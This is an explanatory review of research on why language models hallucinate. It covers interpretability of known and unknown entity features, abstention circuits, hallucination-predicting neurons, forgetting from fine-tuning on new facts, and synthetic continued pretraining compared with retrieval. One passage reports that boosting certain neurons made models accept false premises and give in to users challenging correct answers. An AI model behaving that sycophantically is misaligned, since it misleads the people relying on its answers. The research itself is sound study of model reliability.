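| A paper by Karpathy | a paper he did not write | "known answer" and "known entity" lowered strongly | eventually declines |

The third row goes against the account, since raising the "unknown name" features should have made Claude decline to answer. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases were chosen from its successes.

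The Karpathy case may help explain why models invent references even though most titles appear many times in the training data. A familiar author's name could be enough to stop a model from declining to answer, even when it can't recall any of that author's titles.

Karpathy is a single example, but Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar pattern in 12,293 factual prompts. They sorted the wrong answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by how much each depended on the name in the prompt, which they measured by blocking attention to the name and recording how far the output probabilities moved. An error counted as "associated" if the probabilities moved more than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. An example of an associated error is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago, a city that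 often appears alongside him in the training data. Guessing Portland for the birthplace of an obscure Brenda Johnston is an unassociated error.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing hallucination detectors found the unassociated errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) For associated errors, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

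Associated errors are also more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of answers about those with the most. Another 34% of answers in the most-viewed group were unassociated errors, so about three in ten wrong answers about popular subjects were associated errors, the kind that detectors tend to miss.

### The earlier study of Gemma and Llama

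Anthropic's work built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights and reproduced its main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

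For each feature, they took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones. To find features for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They then picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four entity types. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature was active on the correct names.

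The features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat model. Raising the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which normally use that attention to retrieve facts about the entity.

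Both studies found that models have separate features for familiar and unfamiliar names, and that changing these features can produce both refusals and hallucinations. Their results differ on how much an "unknown" feature can do, because Anthropic's team could not make Claude decline the Jordan question by raising its "unknown name" features. Only Anthropic's study describes a default tendency to decline. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in a base model, so fine-tuning probably connects an existing signal of familiarity to declining.

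Later studies found that other models also treat familiar and unfamiliar names differently. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) recovered facts about real people from the activations of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, such as alternating current for Tesla, but only fragments of the name for invented people. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that turning off individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, made it lose its knowledge of one particular entity in 131 of 200 cases. The effect was much less consistent in other model families.

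### Steering beyond the normal range

Ferrando and colleagues steered with changes about twice as large as the activations themselves. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, argue that such large changes may have effects that play no part in the model's normal operation. They tested the same Gemma features by copying a feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one. They then measured how much of the normal difference in declining this reproduced:

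$$\rho = \frac{Y_{\text{copied}} - Y_{\text{known}}}{Y_{\text{unknown}} - Y_{\text{known}}}$$

Each Y is the share of questions the model declines to answer. Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of questions about known ones. If copying the feature raises the 10% to 15%, ρ is 5/50, or 0.1, so the feature by itself accounts for a tenth of the difference.

Che and Li found that this fraction was small for the published features. The "unknown" feature changed the model's behavior strongly only when they pushed it beyond its natural range. The test was not too insensitive to find effects at natural values, since it detected one for a separate direction linked to refusing instructions. They also mention a replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model, where steering a single feature did not improve calibration and removing several features increased hallucination.

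The same objection applies to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, in which Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) made Qwen3-4B decline more or less often by adding or subtracting a direction computed from pairs of questions about real and fictional entities. It may also apply to Claude, given the large changes that Anthropic's team needed. But Che and Li did not test Claude, and Anthropic changed groups of features instead of single ones. So it is well established that models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but much less certain that the published features normally make them decline.

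### Declining as a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe almost the opposite of Anthropic's default. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on questions that have no definite answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. Before each response, they subtracted the model's score for the most likely first token of a reply such as "I don't know" from its score for the most likely first token of an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

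The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had a signal that something was missing. But the margin still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that push towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that push towards declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

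Strengthening the later parts up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used both groups of parts improved the decision to answer or decline by 12.2 percentage points on average and cut refusals of answerable questions to 12.7%. The models' activations therefore contain information about when to decline that their outputs don't fully reflect.

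Removing the parts that supposedly promote answering flipped 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This result doesn't fit a simple opposition between the two groups. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also encode much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions.

Their findings suggest that declining by default may be specific to how Anthropic trained Claude. They don't refute Anthropic's findings, because the models differ and a question that nobody can answer is different from a question about a person the model has no information about.

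### Neurons linked to hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at individual neurons instead of features. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. From these they trained a classifier to predict hallucination using as few neurons as possible. In each of six models, it needed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. The table shows the percentage of responses it classified correctly, then the percentage with the same number of random neurons.

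| Model | Trivia questions | Questions about invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (random 61.7) | 91.1 (random 80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (random 61.1) | 86.6 (random 57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (random 62.0) | 71.9 (random 56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (random 65.2) | 95.9 (random 58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (random 56.1) | 43.1 (random 50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (random 68.4) | 96.7 (random 69.6) |

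The selected neurons outperformed random ones in every case except invented entities in Llama-3.1-8B. Making the selected neurons more active generally made the models more compliant. The models accepted false premises more often, for instance by describing cats' feathers, and gave in more often when a user challenged a correct answer. The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, which fits the statistical argument that hallucination begins in pretraining.

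*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on two Gemma models with 4 billion weights and again found neurons that predict hallucination. But of the 22 neurons selected in one model across three sets of questions, 19 had close substitutes the classifier could have used instead, and none was selected for all three sets. The neurons are therefore better understood as samples of a widespread signal than as the place where hallucination happens.

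Turning them off didn't make the model more accurate either. Its score on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while turning off random neurons gave 48.2%. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so some of this drop could come from questions the model began to decline.

### Applying this to database queries

None of these studies tested text-to-SQL, and most used short questions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

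If the prompt didn't list the stored values, the filter that used 'M' instead of 'Male' resembles the Karpathy case, since gender is a familiar kind of column, but the resemblance is not evidence of a shared mechanism. To test for one, researchers would have to find features that are active when a model invents a filter value, then check whether reducing their activation, within its natural range, makes the model ask for the stored value or decline.

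## Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Several experiments since 2024 have found that as a model learns new facts through fine-tuning, it begins to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. A bank that fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about its own products, to stop it from inventing answers about them, could therefore introduce errors on other subjects.

In these experiments, "hallucination" means a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This is narrower than OpenAI's definition because it excludes invented answers about things the model never knew. Most of the experiments use short questions and answers. A later section covers a different method, further training on large amounts of restated text.

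### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether training a model to state facts it has no basis for also teaches it to make things up. Several researchers had already suggested that it might.

The team first tested which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a collection built from the public database Wikidata, and put each one to the base model in ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort each fact into one of four categories, a method they call SliCK.

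| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 random draws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all right | (not used) | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | some right | (not used) | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | none right | at least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | none right | none right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

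About a third of the facts were unknown. The "unknown" label seems reliable, because the models in the main comparison of categories got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, even after fine-tuning on other facts.

### New facts are slow to learn

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model many times, always on 6,142 examples, and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They trained for up to 50 epochs (passes through the examples), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training examples, so the model could answer them only from what it already knew.

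The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. When half of the examples were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point, after the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. It then fell to 38.8% as the model learned the rest. (The scores are low because the test set also contains many facts that the model didn't know.)

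A simple equation describes the relation well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the number of training examples, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points, close to the observed drop of 4.2.

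This explains why stopping early helped. The best stopping point came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned few of the new facts and so had forgotten little of what it knew. Removing the unknown examples hardly changed accuracy at that point, but it made a large difference after 50 epochs. Early stopping therefore protects old knowledge mostly by preventing the model from learning new facts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to add them.

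The team also trained the model on one category at a time to see which knowledge it lost. Each cell below gives accuracy at the best stopping point and then after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known questions | Maybe known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
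| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model got more than four in ten of the highly known questions wrong. The table also shows that overall accuracy was highest after training on maybe known facts, not highly known ones, because this training improved the model's answers to questions it had previously got right only some of the time.

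The team also replaced the answers to the unknown training examples with "I don't know". With half of the examples unknown, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong after ordinary training. After 50 epochs, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%, although the model answered slightly fewer questions.

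These results come from a single model. The team didn't repeat the study on others because sorting the facts alone took more than 15 million model runs. They report that Meta's Llama 3 developers nevertheless applied the finding, keeping the fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Eight thousand new facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They simplified it by using only the two extreme categories, training the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as which country a place is in or which language a work is in. They then tested the models on held-out highly known facts.

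In the first epoch or two, the smallest model learned the question-and-answer format and got 93% of the held-out facts right. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%, and the decline stopped once it had learned them. When fine-tuned without the unknown facts, the same model ended at 96%, so the fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss. The two larger models ended at about 85% or 86%, which was 11 to 12 points lower than without the unknown facts.

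The models forgot facts more easily when they knew them less well. Accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from 64% to 43% in the smallest model and by 18 to 19 percentage points in the larger ones. But leaving out the unknown facts reduced the smallest model's accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to below 5%, whereas ordinary training on the mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on well-known facts makes weakly known ones harder for the model to recall.

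### Training only the attention layers

A language model's layers have attention heads and feed-forward parts. The feed-forward parts contain most of the neurons, and earlier research had linked them with storing facts. Kaplan's team therefore froze one group of weights and trained the other. The table below gives the results for the smallest model. Its last two rows cover the team's other remedy and the comparison without new facts, which are discussed later.

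| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, no new facts | none to learn | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights kept accuracy on the held-out facts at 93%, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned to answer in the right format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts. This method could suit a developer who wants to teach a model a task rather than new facts.

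Freezing works because it stops the model from learning new facts, and the choice of which weights to freeze seems to matter less. When the team trained only part of the feed-forward weights, the model learned 24% of the new facts and kept 88% of the old ones, a result between the two extremes. Freezing was also less reliable in the larger models, where training all the attention weights did not prevent the loss of old facts, and the team had to restrict training to one weight matrix in each attention layer.

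### Self-distillation

The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts but penalises it for changing its other predictions. The model learns to imitate an earlier copy of itself, rather than a different, usually larger model as in ordinary distillation.

Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format. They froze a copy of it as the "teacher" and continued training the original, the "student", on the mixture of known and new facts. The student minimises the sum of two losses:

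$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_j/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{student}}_j/\tau)\Big)\right]$$

- θ stands for the student's weights and θ₁ for the teacher's.
- L_task is the usual cross-entropy loss on the training answers.
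- z_j is the list of scores for every possible token at position j, n is the number of positions, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. E is the average over the training examples.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty (here 1), and the temperature τ sets how much the most probable tokens dominate the comparison (here 0.5).

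A student can learn a new fact while copying a teacher that doesn't know it, as an example with τ = 1 shows. Suppose the question is which country an unfamiliar town is in, and the training answer is Greece. The teacher gives Italy 40%, Spain 30%, Greece 10% and other countries 20%. The task loss alone would push the probability of Greece towards 100%. The sum of the two losses is lowest when the student gives Greece 55%, Italy 20%, Spain 15% and other countries 10%. Greece is now the most probable answer, and the student still ranks the remaining countries as the teacher did.

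With this penalty the smallest model learned the new facts almost as well as in ordinary training, and accuracy on the held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak of 93%. The larger models ended 2 to 3 points below the version trained without new facts.

A teacher copy frozen before any fine-tuning slowed learning, and one frozen after several epochs had already lost some facts. The comparison with the teacher can also be limited to likely tokens. In a related test, a penalty on the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect.

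Methods that restrict how much the weights change, rather than how much the predictions change, worked less well. The best of them was LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It kept 83% of the held-out facts, 5 percentage points more than ordinary training.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Developers rarely fine-tune on lists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the smallest model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and replies. Another model picked out examples that contained facts, and the team wrote test questions about them. A judge model assessed reply quality by comparing replies to 200 instructions with reference replies, and the base model scored 38.8%.

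| Training | Replies preferred after epoch 4 | Held-out facts at the start | Held-out facts after epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 50.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Attention weights only | 47.2% | 81.7% | 86.0% |

The team concludes that both remedies also work on realistic data. The results are consistent with this, but the differences are small. The factual test has 229 questions, so the drop from 82.1% to 79.5% is about six questions. The judge's scores for the same base model ranged from 37.8% to 39.8% across runs, so self-distillation's 1.8-point lead in preferred replies could be due to chance.

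The paper reports a larger drop of 7.4 points for ordinary training, because it measures from the peak of 86.9% that ordinary training reached after the third epoch. Neither remedy ever scored as high, so a developer who cared only about these facts could have stopped training then and needed no remedy. But the replies were best after the fourth epoch, when accuracy on the facts had already dropped to 80.3%.

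### Three explanations

Researchers have suggested three reasons why new facts damage old ones.

One possible explanation is that the model learns to answer without drawing on its knowledge, because every training example rewards an answer, even when the model has no basis for one. Gekhman and colleagues favor this explanation because accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, could lead to wrong answers about who founded a company. In their fitted equation for such questions, learning new facts still lowered accuracy, with a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds of questions used in training.

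Another possibility is limited capacity. If the weights can hold only so many facts, new ones may push out old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about, and affect old facts fairly evenly.

Kaplan's team favors interference between similar facts as the explanation. A model represents similar names with similar activations, so teaching it a fact about one name also affects its answers about similar names. If so, teaching it facts about names unlike any it has seen should do little damage.

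### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues compared the explanations by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Half of the experiments used place names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and countries were the same in both halves, and the number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

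The model learned all the new facts in every case. A million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about random identifiers lowered it by about 4 points. Replacing the countries, which were the answers, with invented names or random labels made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the places.

This is strong evidence against limited capacity, at least at this scale, since the model had room for a million extra facts. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model learns to answer even when it lacks the fact. Both kinds of places were equally unknown, but an identifier looks so unlike a normal name that the model could learn to guess about identifiers without guessing more about real places. The test also covers only facts the model had previously learned, so it can't show whether the model became more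 likely to invent answers about people or places it had never encountered.

Intermediate cases support the interference explanation. The team replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations for each kind of place and those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They then trained on 10,000 facts about each kind of place.

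| Kind of place | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model's activations for real places also shifted about twice as much when it learned name-like places (11%) as when it learned identifiers (5%). When it learned name-like places with self-distillation, the shift was also about 5%.

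A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a vector k for the subject to a vector u for the answer. One training step on a new fact, such as Bergadena being in Greece, then changes the score of an answer y for an old subject, such as Milan, by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

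Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets denote the similarity of two vectors. The answer term is the same whether the new place is called Bergadena or Loc_fcfb46ee, but the subject term is larger for Bergadena. Once the model assigns a probability near 1 to Bergadena being in Greece, ū almost equals the vector for Greece and the change approaches zero. This fits the observation that the damage stops once the model has learned the new facts.

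The team extends this to many facts by predicting that the chance of forgetting an old fact rises with S, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old one. This correctly predicts the order of the four kinds of place in the table, but it is less accurate when the number of facts also varies. With the measured similarities, S is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage than the name-like places, but they did less than half as much. Kaplan's team describes the account as qualitative, and the raw similarities are probably not the right quantity for the formula.

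If the finding holds more widely, a bank would risk less by fine-tuning a model on account codes than on new product names that resemble existing ones. However, none of these experiments involved database queries.

### Overconfidence about unfamiliar people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in a much smaller model, with 44 million weights (not counting those that represent tokens). They trained it from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birthdate, university, employer and three other attributes. This gave them full control over what the model could know.

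The model first learned how common each attribute value was, such as how many people attended each university. Its performance then stayed level for a long time before it learned facts about individuals. As soon as it did, it also became overconfident about people who were not in the data. It put too much probability on particular wrong answers for these people, when the best prediction would have matched how common each university was. It was still less confident about these answers than about facts it had learned.

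This overconfidence appeared before any fine-tuning, in a model that had only learned to predict text. A model can therefore guess confidently about people it has no information on without being fine-tuned on unknown facts, though such fine-tuning may make the problem worse. The result is consistent with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that such errors begin in pretraining.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within the first few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training data caused no such loss and raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. As in the Kaplan team's results, the damage came from the new facts rather than from further training alone. Mixing biographies of the old people into the fine-tuning data reduced the amount of knowledge lost by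 the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

The two studies differ on when the damage occurs. Zucchet's model lost old facts before it had learned much about the new people, while in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues the decline kept pace with the learning of new facts. If the damage can come first, stopping training early is not always safe. Zucchet's model was much smaller and used artificial data, which may explain the difference, but neither study tests this.

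The studies largely agree on where the damage happens. Zucchet's team found that the model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the main results in a tiny network with no attention, which suggests that the damage is in the feed-forward layers. This matches the finding that training only the feed-forward weights causes the full loss. The tiny network forgot facts even though it represented subjects as random vectors, which have little in common. It had to store 8,192 facts with only 256 neurons, so interference may not require similar names when a network has little capacity.

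### When a whole type of fact is new

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues asked whether it matters how the new facts are distributed. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 about 2,000 of them through further pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown to it. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes, but made every question about one of the attributes concern an unknown person.

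| Type made unknown | Accuracy on that type, all training facts known | Accuracy on that type, after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three types changed little, because the model was still training on known examples of them. On a separate set of real-world questions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. When the training data included some known facts of the affected type, the damage grew slowly at first. When it included none, even a few unknown facts did severe damage. A developer who looks only at the overall share of unknown facts, as in the equation fitted to PaLM 2-S, could therefore underestimate the risk.

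The damage here was large after only three epochs. By contrast, PaLM 2-S trained only on unknown facts still answered over 95% of highly known questions correctly at its best stopping point. One likely reason is that Dang's model had learned its "known" facts shortly before and retained them less reliably. Known facts may also have been easier to lose in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

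Dang and colleagues attribute the damage to a drop in attention to the person's name. After training on new facts, the model attended less to the name when producing an answer, and it made more errors as this attention fell. A penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their earlier values reduced the damage. But on the real-world questions, accuracy improved under the penalty even though attention to names fell further. This weakens the case that the drop in attention to the name causes the damage.

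The finding seems to contradict the stable attention patterns in Zucchet's model and the result that training only the feed-forward weights causes the full loss. The second conflict may be only apparent, because attention depends on activations as well as weights, so changes to the feed-forward weights can shift attention even when the attention weights are frozen.

Dang's team also found that training on a small number of known facts at the end repaired much of the damage. When these facts made up 20% of the training data, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in throughout training worked less well. The late examples helped even with types of facts they didn't cover, so the model wasn't just relearning what it had lost.

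Finally, the team tested how the damage spreads between questions and found that similar wording mattered much more than similar meaning. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and tested it on variants about people it knew. Accuracy fell by 18.8% on questions with similar wording and the same meaning, and by 16.6% on those with similar wording and a different meaning, such as whether the year is even. On questions with different wording, it fell by 6.7% if the meaning was the same and by 5.9% if it was different.

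This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues that similarity drives the damage, but it suggests a different reading of their experiment. They describe Bergadena and Bergamo as semantically similar, meaning that the model treats both as cities. Both names also begin with "Berga", and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of similar spelling from that of similar meaning.

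## Teaching a document collection by restating it, compared with looking it up

The fine-tuning experiments taught models isolated facts through short questions and answers. A bank that wants a model to answer questions about its products usually has documents instead, and the model has never seen them. The bank can train the model on these documents or use retrieval to put relevant passages into the prompt.

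### Rare facts and an early comparison

Models learn a fact poorly if they see it only a few times. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention the people, places or things in a question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more accurately models answered. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents. Retrieval made accuracy depend less on how often a fact had appeared.

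Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, directly compared fine-tuning with retrieval as ways of adding knowledge. They trained Llama 2 models on paraphrased Wikipedia articles, which brought no consistent improvement, according to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024). *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the comparison as evidence that retrieval is hard to beat.

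### Writing about pairs of names

Yang's team at Stanford suspected that paraphrases of a document are too similar to teach a model much. They used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, from a reading comprehension test called QuALITY. The test has 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about these texts. The team added the title and author to every question so that a model could answer from memory.

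The EntiGraph method has two steps. GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then takes pairs and triples from the list and writes a new text about how the items in each are related in that document. This turned the original 1.3 million tokens into 455 million.

Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of the questions correctly before training and 56.2% after further pretraining on the EntiGraph texts. Training on the original documents alone lowered its accuracy. With retrieval, the untrained model scored 60.4%, so training on the EntiGraph texts achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval. The model trained on those texts did best with retrieval added, at 62.6%. Finding the right article was easy here, since it was among the retrieved passages for 99.6% of the questions.

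### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to restate each document. They first prompt it for study strategies that suit the document, such as a timeline for a historical period. They then prompt it to apply each strategy to the document, and use the results as training text. In a "task-specific" version, the first prompt mentions a trivia competition, and the model writes questions that cover the whole document, followed by a strategy for memorizing each kind of information.

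The team, from Meta and Berkeley, used two benchmarks. SimpleWikiQA contains the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia article as a source. FinanceBench contains questions about the financial filings of public companies. Some only require finding a figure, while others require reasoning. For each method of restating, the team generated about 4 billion words and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, mixed with 10% ordinary pretraining text to limit damage to the model's existing knowledge. GPT-4o graded the answers.

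| Method | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
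| No training, right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, right document in the prompt | 90.6% | 92.5% | 57.4% |

On SimpleWikiQA, Active Reading was about four times as accurate as plain repetition and matched the untrained 8B model with the right document in its prompt. That match is less impressive because the untrained 8B model is a weak reader. The 70B model got 90.6% from the same documents. On FinanceBench, putting the document in the prompt worked much better than any kind of training, especially for questions that require reasoning. The comparison assumes that retrieval always finds the right document. Lin and colleagues accept that a substantial gap remains between their method and retrieval.

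### Why variety helps

A model can learn more from restatements of a document even when they contain no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified picture in which facts are links between names. Suppose a document says on one page that Lena owns a bakery and on another that the bakery is in Ghent. A model trained on it may learn both links without learning that Lena's business is in Ghent. An EntiGraph text about Lena and Ghent states this directly.

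In the mathematical version, each step picks two names at random. If a chain of links in the documents leads from one to the other, the step adds a direct link from the starting name to every name along the chain. After t steps, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\Big)$$

- p is the share of links that the documents state directly.
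- C sets how much the restatements can add. It depends on how many pairs of names a chain connects.
- μ(k) is the share of these pairs that the restatements fill in at the rate a_k. Some pairs come up along many chains and get their link early, while others take much longer.

The share grows steadily at first, then log-linearly, so each doubling of the text adds about the same number of points. It levels off once the restatements cover everything that follows from the documents. The formula fits the measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens.

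This can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing raised accuracy on SimpleWikiQA from 15.9% to 25.7%. Under the formula, it should not help at all, since a model learns a link from a single exposure and a paraphrase adds no links. Another likely factor, which Yang and colleagues also mention, is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. More varied texts are more likely to state a fact in both directions.

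Lin and colleagues checked whether Active Reading texts contained the test answers more often. In a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers contained the most test answers, but the model learned less from them than from the Active Reading texts. The Active Reading texts shared less wording with one another than the other methods' texts did. This fits the idea that variety helps, but it is only a correlation across a few methods.

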